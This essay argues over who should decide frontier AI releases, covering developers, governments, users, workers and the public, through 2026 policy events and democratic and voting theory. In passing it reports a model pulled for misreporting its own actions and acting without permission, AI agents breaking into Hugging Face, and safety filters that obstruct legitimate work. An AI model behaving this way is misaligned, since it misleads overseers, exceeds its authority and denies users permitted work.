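# Who should decide whether frontier AI is deployed: the case for sharing the decision among developers, users, workers and the public

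## What is decided when a frontier model is deployed, and who decides now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build such models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. These companies decide whether to release a new model, to whom, and on what terms. Since June 2026, the US executive branch has also taken part in the decision. Users, workers whose jobs the models change, and the public have no formal role. People disagree about whether they should have one and how large it should be, and the companies' chief executives have joined the debate.

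Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually happens in steps. A company's own staff use the model first. The company may then open it to a few chosen customers, and later to anyone who signs up or pays. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it as an open-weight model. Access can stay limited to chosen customers for months. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations in April 2026. On June 2 it was still only widening that group, from roughly 50 to 200, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

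A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. Meta tried a compromise with its LLaMA model by giving the weights to researchers case by case, but somebody leaked them about a week later, according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023). A developer's refusal to deploy is also effective only until somebody else can build the same thing. The same paper describes a Google team that withheld the code for a technique for cloning artistic styles because it feared misuse. One person rebuilt the technique on an open image model within 11 days and then published the result.

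Four groups have a stake in these choices. Developers are the companies that build the models, acting through their owners, boards and managers. Users are the people and organisations that use the models. Workers include the developers' own staff and the far larger number of people elsewhere whose jobs AI changes. The public is everyone who lives with the effects, including people who never use a model. The groups overlap a good deal. A hospital administrator might use a model every day, lose part of her job to it, vote in national elections and own a small share of the developer through her pension. A scheme that gave each group its own vote would count her four times.

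### The parts of a decision

A developer makes many decisions when it releases a model. By the time OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, it had set the prices, picked the first customers and set up automatic filters to interrupt answers that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It had also accepted that the filters would sometimes obstruct legitimate work, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A security researcher who finds the filters too strict wants a say in a different decision from a citizen who thinks the model should not have been released.

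The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen offered a way of taking such decisions apart in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They divided the decisions of an organisation into four steps:

- **Initiation:** someone proposes a course of action. Here, managers propose to release a model on a certain date, to certain customers, at a certain price.
- **Ratification:** someone with authority approves the proposal or turns it down.
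- **Implementation:** staff carry it out, which for a model means opening access, running the filters and signing contracts.
- **Monitoring:** someone checks the results and rewards or corrects the people responsible. For a model this includes watching for misuse and tightening the terms or withdrawing access.

Fama and Jensen argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, the people who propose and carry out a decision should not also approve and monitor it. They assumed that investors bear those consequences. With frontier AI, some of the largest possible losses would fall on people who have invested nothing, so shareholders are not the only people with a stake in who approves and monitors decisions.

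A decision right is recognised authority to propose, approve, block or reverse a decision. A veto is the strongest case, since it lets one party block a decision alone. Consultation is weaker because a company that consults someone may change its plans but is not obliged to.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. On those facts, the researchers had a good deal of influence, which is easy to confuse with the power to decide. They persuaded the company, but the company made the decision not to ship.

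### Sharing the decision and sharing the product

Companies often promise to "democratise" AI, and Seger and colleagues distinguish four things this can mean. Democratising *use* means making AI tools easy for many people to obtain. Democratising *development* means helping more people to design and build AI systems, for instance by sharing models or computing power. Democratising *profits* means spreading the money that AI companies earn. Democratising *governance*, the only one of the four that concerns who decides, means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop, share and regulate AI.

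The distinction matters because the four can conflict. If the public had a say and preferred to restrict access to some kinds of model, more democratic governance would lead to less democratic use, and fewer outsiders could build on those models. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people other than pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it directly, and someone could use it to find new toxins. A society might reasonably choose to let a few licensed users run the tool and then make the resulting medicines available to everyone who needs them.

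Seger and colleagues conclude that sharing AI's use, development and profits more widely has no inherent value, only value that depends on the interests of the people affected. Governance therefore has a special role, because it is how people decide how far to pursue the other three. It also means that a company can offer everyone a free chatbot without sharing any of the decisions about it.

### What the developers decide

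In the United States the power to approve a release still belongs, as a matter of law, to the developer. OpenAI has described its own procedure in some detail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. (Who sits on such boards, and who appoints them, varies from company to company.)

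OpenAI (2026) set out the test in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. Staff estimate the risk of severe harm, which includes materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They look at four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why.

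This is a real check, and judging by GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back. But the company both sets the standard and judges whether its own model meets it. The test also leaves out some harms. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the Center for American Progress cites, lists mass job displacement among the systemic risks of AI. None of OpenAI's categories covers this, so a model could pass even if it put a million people out of work.

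### What the US government decides

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a label that the director of the National Security Agency assigns after classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", including operators of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days may end well before any public release. Earlier drafts had reportedly set the period at 90 days. The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together, though the order has no criteria for choosing them, as the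 summary on Mondaq points out.

The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The administration could hardly have gone further on its own because, as Just Security explains, a compulsory permit would have needed a basis in an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme has an obvious gap, since a major developer can decline to take part. It left open for Congress whether to require testing before release.

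On June 12, days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone. The ban covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to DW, and the department lifted it on June 30. Although the ban was formally a limit on exports, it effectively took both models off the market for almost three weeks.

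Later in June the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. Accounts of the terms differ slightly. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the names of its first customers with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement than the company had expected, in which the government approved each customer and there were about 20 partners at launch. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a "green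 light" for general release. A White House official rejected that phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Ten days later CNBC reported that, according to two people familiar with the matter, the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, republished by ChinaTechNews). Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had each run their own early-access programmes. One person said that partners in future rollouts would need explicit government approval. The sources were anonymous, and the White House repeated its denial.

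The denial is correct about licensing, since no American law requires a company to ask permission, but it omits the export controls. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the threat of more such controls has in effect turned the voluntary scheme into a licensing system, and that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank inferred that motive; OpenAI said a limited preview offered the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. But if that was its reason, OpenAI presumably believed that refusing could delay the release, and a government able to impose that delay has some of the power of a licensing authority without the published rules.

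The administration finished the framework on August 1, according to an official who confirmed this to CBS News without describing its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House previewed it to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to ask for its publication (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). By mid-October it was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner also warns that the secrecy could let an administration make one political party a trusted partner before an election and refuse the other, and nobody outside would know.

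### The accord with six companies

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed an accord on frontier AI at the White House. The companies committed to setting up internal controls, having an independent external auditor assess them, and creating a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether to turn the commitments into law later, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

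The six companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 to set dates. By the end of December, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies have committed to having minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, CNA reported. OpenAI had already signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, promising them access to unreleased models, source code and training data. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

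In Fama and Jensen's terms, the accord adds to monitoring but does not change ratification. An auditor who finds a model unsafe can report it to the board committee, but the published commitments do not let the auditor or the government stop the release. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over the industry, but the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* noted that it was unclear who would sit on it and whether its decisions would have any force.

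### What other governments can block

The European Union has given a public body more formal power over models than any other democracy has. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The power applies to models on the European market, and developers do not need a licence from the Commission before launching a model.

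California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but they do not need a state agency's approval to release a model. Anthropic supported the act but considers transparency measures like it insufficient against the gravest risks. The state can still go to court, but such action comes after the harm. In November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

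China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public generative AI services that could sway opinion. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes government vetting of models, describes the result as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what content those products may produce. The institute is warning Washington against adopting a similar system, but the example also shows that a government can hold a veto over deployment without the decision being democratic.

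### What users, workers and the public lack

The table sets out who could do what in December 2026. It covers formal powers and leaves out influence through publicity, lobbying or persuasion.

| | Propose a release | Approve or refuse it | Restrict or reverse it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the weights are public |
| US executive | No | No, though OpenAI has followed its requests | Yes, through export controls |
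| European Commission | No | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Chinese regulators | No | Yes, for public services in China | Yes, within China |
| Users | No | No | No, though they can stop using the model |
| Lab employees | Only as part of their job | No | No |
| Workers elsewhere | No | No | No |
| The public | No | No | Only through governments and courts |

Even consultation is limited. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may draw on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies when it identifies risks. Users and employees have a role later, when they might report problems with a model already in use, but workers in other industries have no role.

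Executive Order 14409 does not fill the gap. Like most executive orders, it ends with a clause saying it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a citizen who thought a review was careless, or a hospital left off the list of trusted partners, could not rely on the order in court. The public has some control because it elects the president who signed the order, but that control is distant when voters cannot read the framework his officials apply.

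### Two chief executives on their own power

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that such decisions should not be theirs alone. In a November 2025 interview for CBS News's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, as Fortune (2025) reported. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions.

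The exchange circulated again a year later, and a column in the conservative outlet Townhall responded that nobody should have elected them. It argued that companies are accountable to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of their products, and that a vote can make a decision legitimate without making it competent.

Altman went further than Amodei, at least on paper. In April 2026 he put "democratization" first among OpenAI's principles. He wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the company must give everyone access to AI and also ensure that people make key decisions "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", rather than leaving them to AI labs alone. This extends democratization beyond wider use to what Seger and colleagues mean by governance. Altman did not say which decisions count as key, which processes he had in mind, or whether "egalitarian"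 means one vote each or something looser, such as equal concern for everyone's interests. He also reserved OpenAI's right to change the principles, provided it explains when, how and why.

Two months later OpenAI objected to how the government had limited GPT-5.6, writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. This objection is in some tension with the April statement, since the White House is at least an elected office, but one can want democratic decisions and still object to a private request from officials working without published rules. OpenAI also said it was helping the administration develop a repeatable process.

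In an essay of June 10, 2026, Amodei wrote that government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes combining that power with transparency and independent evaluation. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to force Anthropic's newest models off the market.

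## Why might everyone be owed a say?

Neither Amodei's discomfort nor Altman's promise explains why anyone outside a company would be entitled to a part in its decisions. Democratic theorists have given several answers, mostly with governments in mind, and four could apply to a model release. The release affects people, may subject them to a power they cannot control, lets a few people decide a matter of public concern for everyone else, and exposes people to risks they never accepted.

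### People whom a release affects

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects is entitled to a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law and illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The project gives some regions a milder climate and others worse storms, so under the principle everyone on earth should have a say in it. Like the billionaire, an AI developer is a private party whose technology affects people in every country.

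Applied to a model, the argument runs:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects is entitled to a say in it.
2. Releasing a frontier model affects its users, people whose work it changes and people whom others might harm with it.
3. So all of these people are entitled to a say in the release.

The second premise is easy to accept but hard to apply, because who is affected depends on what is decided. A translator may lose work if a developer releases a model, and a patient may go without a drug the model would have helped to find if the developer holds it back. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), concluded that everyone whom any possible outcome might affect is owed a say, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but objects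 that the principle then can't serve its original purpose of defining who belongs to a voting public. The objection has less force for frontier AI than for a town's parking rules, since a widely released model might actually affect nearly everyone.

The philosopher Carol Gould sets a higher bar for having a say. In a chapter of *Taming Economic Power* (Fung and Gray, 2024), she argues that outsiders have a claim to "democratic input" when a decision could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. This input can range from a hearing to a full vote. In her view, decision-makers cannot meet the claim by imagining how distant people will fare. A company does roughly that when its own staff estimate the harm a model might cause.

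Robert Nozick rejected the first premise. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), he imagined four men proposing to one woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all four, but they have no right to vote on whom she marries. He also gave the example of the Symphony of the Air, an orchestra that depended on its conductor, Arturo Toscanini, for its income. Most of the musicians would probably have had to take worse jobs if he had retired, but the decision was still his. In a third example, someone lends a group a bus for a year and then wants it back. The borrowers have come to depend on it, but they have no say in what happens to it. Nozick doubted that any significant decisions remained after excluding those that others have a right to make and those that would violate people's rights, which are forbidden anyway.

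Some effects of a model release fit these cases well. A start-up that built its product on a model has much the same complaint as the bus borrowers when the developer withdraws it, and a rival that loses customers to a better model is like the rejected suitor. But a patient whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack has lost something she had a claim to, whereas the suitor never had a claim to the marriage. The attacker violated her rights, and the developer made the attack more likely. Whether the developer had a right to do that is in dispute, and its ownership of the model does not settle the question.

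A common reply to Nozick is that rights protect some interests and votes protect others. Goodin accepts a version of this in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), writing that the all-affected principle settles only who votes on matters that should be put to a vote. Other principles determine which matters those are. In the same volume, Anna Stilz extends the protection of rights from individuals to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If all of them could have voted on admissions, they would probably have admitted themselves. Harvard may choose without them, but it may not reject them because of their race or religion. This limit on Harvard's power protects applicants without giving them any part in its decisions.

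Stilz also doubts that votes always protect the people who most need protection. Suppose factories in Peru, which has about 30 million people, pollute the air of Bolivia, which has about 10 million. In a joint vote, Peruvians whose jobs depend on the factories could outvote the Bolivians. A commission that heard the Bolivians and let them appeal might treat them more fairly. Similarly, if most people gained a cheap assistant from a new model while a minority lost their livelihoods, a vote might do little to protect the minority.

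I find this persuasive about particular decisions, but somebody still has to decide where the developer's rights end.

Harvard's case is easy because the law against discrimination already exists. No comparable law sets how much extra risk of cyberattack a company may create. Stilz replies that any legitimate authority must respect certain core rights, such as privacy and freedom of conscience, but a right to release whatever model one has built is hardly one of them. The all-affected principle therefore applies more strongly to the rules for releases than to each release made under them.

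In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) disputes the ownership claim itself. AI systems often include other people's open-source code and publicly subsidised technology, and developers sometimes train them on unjustly acquired data. Nozick can answer the first two points, since the borrowers in his example gain no right to the bus by keeping it in good repair. The third is harder for him because his theory requires people to remedy unjust acquisitions. But the developer would owe that remedy to the people whose data it took, and money might be enough.

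### Power that people cannot control

Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and would answer to nobody. Pettit calls this condition domination. To apply his argument to AI, one has to show that developers have this kind of power over people, that those people cannot control it, and that the right remedy is to give them control.

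A state issues commands, punishes disobedience and rules people who cannot easily leave. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state must justify its coercion democratically to everyone it coerces, including foreigners at its border. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that coercion forces a person into a particular course of action, while a guard who turns a migrant away only prevents one. In Miller's view, prevention alone does not give anyone a claim to democratic participation.

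On either account, a developer coerces hardly anyone. Anthropic prevented most organisations from using Mythos, but it forced nobody to buy it. The Commerce Department coerced more clearly when its June order compelled Anthropic to shut foreigners out of two models. Abizadeh's reasoning would suggest that the US owed those foreigners a democratic justification, while Miller could answer that they had lost one option and kept others.

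People who decline a developer's product can still be affected by it. Someone who never uses a chatbot still looks for work in a labour market that chatbots have changed. This gives her grounds for complaint, but it does not yet show that the developer rules her. The employer who screens her application with a model has direct power over her, while the developer is one step removed. The developer was also one step removed in a Kentucky case that Bogiatzis-Gibbons describes, where the state used an automated system that wrongly flagged welfare fraud. Even after the state withdrew the system, social workers did not regain the skills and tasks they had lost.

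If most employers, banks and public agencies came to rely on the same two or three models, a developer's choices about how its model assesses people would work much like a law. An applicant whom one bank turned down would meet the same model at the next. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that "AI already governs", while *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) more cautiously calls the analogy between AI systems and governments a rough one. The cautious view seems right for the decision to release a model, though it would fit less well as customers lost real alternatives.

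Even where a developer dominates people, a vote inside the company is only one possible remedy. Pettit's usual remedy for private domination is law. A law against unfair dismissal, for example, reduces an employer's power over its staff without putting them in charge of the firm. The people must then control the state that makes the law, or the state will dominate them instead.

Stilz doubts that voting gives an individual any control. A diner is more autonomous when she chooses her own meal than when her friends vote on it, and one vote among seven billion is a negligible share of control. Pettit answers in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that citizens can share control equally, so that those who lose can attribute the result to bad luck rather than to somebody else's will. That answer depends on equality, which other theorists treat as the main reason for democracy.

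### Equal standing

Thomas Christiano's argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) starts from disagreement, and its main steps are these:

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, and a just society treats people as equals in a way they can see for themselves.
2. People who share a common world, in which nearly all of their basic interests are interdependent, disagree about how to arrange it.
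3. Everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour the interests they know best, which are usually their own.
4. If some people have more say than others, the rest can see that their interests and judgement count for less.
5. So people who share a common world should have an equal say in the decisions that shape it.

The dispute between OpenAI and the administration over limiting GPT-5.6 is the kind of disagreement Christiano has in mind. Experts can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but they cannot determine from those measurements how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. When a company or a few officials decide that alone, other people's judgement is given no weight.

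Discussion may narrow such disagreements without ending them. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), 28 Montreal residents gave interviews and then rated and ranked images of streets, with some discussion in small groups. The discussions brought them closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed, and they agreed less about how inclusive a street was than about some of its visible features. The study was small and was about streets, but it is some evidence that people need a fair way to decide even after they have heard each other out.

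The weak point in applying Christiano's argument is the common world. He has in mind societies whose members depend on one another across most of life and have roughly equal stakes in the whole. One release does not create such a society. AI policy as a whole, covering jobs, schools, policing and security, comes much closer. His argument therefore supports an equal say over the laws that govern AI more clearly than a referendum on each model. (Whether people with more at stake in a particular decision should have more votes is a separate dispute.)

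Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim against standing below others in a social hierarchy. A tyrant makes people his inferiors, which a storm cannot do even if it causes as much damage. Kolodny thinks no individual should have greater power or authority over others without suitable safeguards, and an equal opportunity to influence political decisions is one way to secure this. A lottery could also provide equal opportunity, so the argument does not require voting.

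This is close to what Amodei was uneasy about when he said that nobody had elected him. The complaint would hold even if he and Altman made excellent decisions. But a person can make choices with serious consequences for others without ranking above them. Toscanini's freedom to retire, for example, did not make him his musicians' superior. Kolodny also allows that unequal power is less objectionable when, for instance, people can leave easily, the power covers few matters, or its holder answers to a body in which everyone has an equal say. A customer who can switch to another model can leave easily, but a bystander can't, and her case against the chief executives grows stronger as their decisions affect more of her life.

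### Consent to risk

In popular debate the complaint is usually about consent. A February 2026 column in Daily Maverick quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that about six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". Harris adds that leaders of the top laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 20 percent and accept that risk. He names none of them. The argument does not depend on that figure, only on the claims that people have a right not to face a serious risk without agreeing to it, that releasing a frontier model creates such a risk, and that nobody asked for their agreement.

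Taken literally, the first claim would forbid most technology. Every car trip poses some risk to pedestrians, and every flight poses some to people on the ground. If each person's consent were necessary, each person would have a veto. If only one person in a million refused to accept a new model, there would be 8,000 refusals among eight billion people, and any one of them would be enough to stop it. The rule might also forbid withholding a model, since patients who could have benefited from it never agreed to go without. Defenders can answer that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but that would not remove the 8,000 vetoes.

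Giving people a right to a say only when a risk is serious helps with the case of cars, but somebody must then decide which risks are serious. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. A person who would bear that risk has no obvious reason to treat the company's judgement as final.

A weaker demand is still defensible. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people both create the risk and benefit from the roads. Frontier AI has more trouble passing it because a handful of companies create the risk and billions of people bear it, some of whom gain little. Spreading the benefits and compensating people for ordinary losses would help, but no payment could compensate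 people killed in a catastrophe.

Those who impose a risk should at least disclose it, justify it to the people who bear it and let somebody else check the justification. Bogiatzis-Gibbons adds that a suitable public body might reasonably accept some risk for the sake of useful innovation, provided it actually decides to. This replaces individual consent with public authorisation, which is how many countries already treat new medicines. The *Daily Maverick* columnist Steven Boykey Sidley wants a public vote but admits he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper".

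### From these arguments to a "right to AI"

Bogiatzis-Gibbons combines the first two arguments. He starts from the principle that people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it should control it, and then limits the principle for practical reasons. States are the main enforcers of laws, and they are very unlikely to let foreigners vote. Democratic bodies are expensive, so there cannot be one for every algorithm. The people affected are also hard to identify, and the group may change quickly.

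He then distinguishes two levels of democratic control. "Weak" control covers only governments' own use of AI, which should be transparent, authorised by law and supervised by a body independent of the executive. "Strong" control extends to private systems and gives affected people binding power, for instance through citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. These bodies would mostly decide which uses of AI to allow, and rarely what companies may build, because he thinks anyone with coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection can build many kinds of model.

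That reason does not apply to frontier models. Bogiatzis-Gibbons himself notes that training large language models takes enormous computing power and favours a market with few firms. A public body could find and supervise a handful of frontier developers far more easily than thousands of hobbyists, so his argument could support public control over releases as well as uses, at least until others can copy the model.

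In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that people have a right to help set an AI system's goals and acceptable risks. This "power right" goes beyond a right to an explanation or to challenge a decision. It draws on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", a right of residents to shape the place they live in. The paper gives four arguments for it: AI affects people's access to things like loans and university places, it can erase minority values, it can narrow what people come to believe, and the public produced the data behind it.

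Mushkani and colleagues rank arrangements on a four-level ladder. On the first level people are only consumers, on the second companies invite limited feedback, on the third governments set the rules, and on the fourth citizens hold considerable authority. Frontier releases in the US are now somewhere between the second and third levels. Even on the fourth level, Mushkani and colleagues would leave technical settings in fields like aviation to specialists, while communities set the overall aims.

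Their examples make a stronger case for a say over how institutions use AI than for a say over releases. An applicant may well deserve a voice in how a university uses a model to choose students, but that does not mean she should help decide whether the developer sells the model. None of the nine projects they review gave participants a vote on releasing a frontier model. They also recommend local AI councils that would begin as advisory bodies and might gain authority over time, so their power right could start out as consultation.

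Mushkani's 2026 thesis limits the claim to cities. Residents would be entitled to notice of the AI systems that affect public space, a share of power over them and a way to challenge them. The city would have to review and re-commission each system periodically. This narrower claim is easier to defend because a city already has the right to decide what it buys, but not whether a company in San Francisco releases a model.

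Other recent work puts less weight on a vote before release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* treats democratic AI as partly a problem of accountability, and argues that members of the public should be able to raise problems together once a system is in use. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* defines legitimacy as people's recognition that a power is rightful, and calls for credible representation, review "with teeth", and reasons that ordinary people can follow. Recognition is useful evidence, but people can accept a power that treats them unfairly, so their recognition cannot replace the arguments about equality and domination.

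### What each argument supports

The all-affected principle supports a hearing for people with serious interests at stake, but it supports a vote only on matters that nobody already has the right to decide alone. The general rules for releasing dangerous models are a better subject for a vote than the launch date of a particular model. If a release would violate someone's rights, that person is owed protection even if the majority wants the release.

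The argument from domination supports limits on a developer's discretion, a way to challenge its decisions, and real alternatives for the people who depend on it. It supports shared democratic control mainly over the state that enforces those limits, but would support more direct control over a developer whose models had become impossible to avoid.

The argument from equality gives the strongest support for an equal say, but only over common rules and the institutions that apply them. Christiano's version requires equal votes on those rules, while Kolodny's could also allow selection by lot. The argument from consent to risk supports disclosure, fair terms and an outside check. It does not give each person a veto, and it requires a vote only if public authorisation requires one.

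A legislature could largely meet all four claims without holding a public vote on any model. It could create an agency that can refuse a release under published criteria and that must hear from the people most at risk, give reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Foreigners would still have no part in choosing the legislature. For harms that cross borders, Stilz suggests international courts or oversight bodies, perhaps with proportionate representation for non-Western states. These could protect people abroad without giving each of them a vote.

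## Should everyone's say be equal, or match what each has at stake?

Christiano's argument for an equal say is weakest when stakes are unequal, such as when a release puts a translator out of work and gives most other people a slightly better assistant. One response is to keep votes equal anyway. Another is a proportional say, which gives people more influence the more they have at stake.

### What equal votes lead to

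The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that equal votes, together with three other modest conditions, lead to majority rule. He considered a choice between two options, such as releasing a model or holding it back, where each voter favours one option or is indifferent. His conditions, which Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, sets out in modern notation, are:

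- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes. A tie counts as a result.
- The rule treats voters equally, so the result stays the same if two people exchange votes.
- The rule treats the options equally, so the result reverses if every voter changes sides.
- The rule responds to voters. If the group is tied or already favours release, and one person moves towards release, the group then favours release.

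The proof starts from the fact that voters count equally, so only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose three people favour release, three oppose it, and the result is release. If all six change sides, the result must change to holding back. But the count is still three against three, and the same count cannot produce two different results. An even split must therefore be a tie. One more vote on either side breaks the tie, and further votes on that side cannot undo the result.

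Any other rule breaks at least one condition. Giving one person two votes treats voters unequally, and requiring a two-thirds majority for release treats the options unequally because it favours holding the model back. Some people would want that bias for a dangerous model.

May's proof assumes that votes are equal, so it can't show that they should be. It also covers only two options, and Hansen recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's criticism that several voting methods satisfy May's conditions when there are more. A developer usually has at least three options: releasing a model to everyone, to selected customers or to nobody. Suppose one voter ranks them in that order. A second prefers selected customers, then nobody, then everyone. A third prefers nobody, then everyone, then selected customers. Two of the three prefer everyone to selected customers, two prefer selected customers to nobody,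 and two prefer nobody to everyone. If the options are voted on two at a time and the loser is dropped, whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the winner.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Now suppose three voters are choosing between two options, and someone can measure on a common scale how a release would affect each of them. The translator would lose 9, and two customers would gain 2 each.

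| | Effect of release | Equal votes | Votes weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | −9 | 1 against | 9 against |
| First customer | +2 | 1 for | 2 for |
| Second customer | +2 | 1 for | 2 for |
| Result | −5 | Approved, 2 to 1 | Rejected, 9 to 4 |

Equal votes can approve a release that does more harm than good, because a vote records which side a person is on but not how much she stands to lose. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey therefore propose, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". By stakes they mean how much a decision affects how well a person's life goes. Losing money counts only to the extent that it makes her life go worse, and neither strong feelings nor expertise entitles anyone to extra votes. Experts may persuade other voters, but knowing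 more about a model gives them no right to represent other people's interests.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote according to their interests, votes weighted in this way always favour the option with the higher total benefit. The total can also give priority to people who are badly off if each person's well-being under each option is put through a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The person's weight is then the difference between the two results. Someone who falls from 16 to 9 has a weight of 1, as does someone who rises from 100 to 121, so the worse-off person's loss of 7 counts as much as the better-off person's gain of 21. Because every option has a total, majorities can no longer form a cycle as they did with the three kinds of release.

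Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote can still be useful when the stakes are already known, because one can often tell how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. The release of a model plainly matters a great deal to translators, for example, but some of them may expect to earn more by using it.

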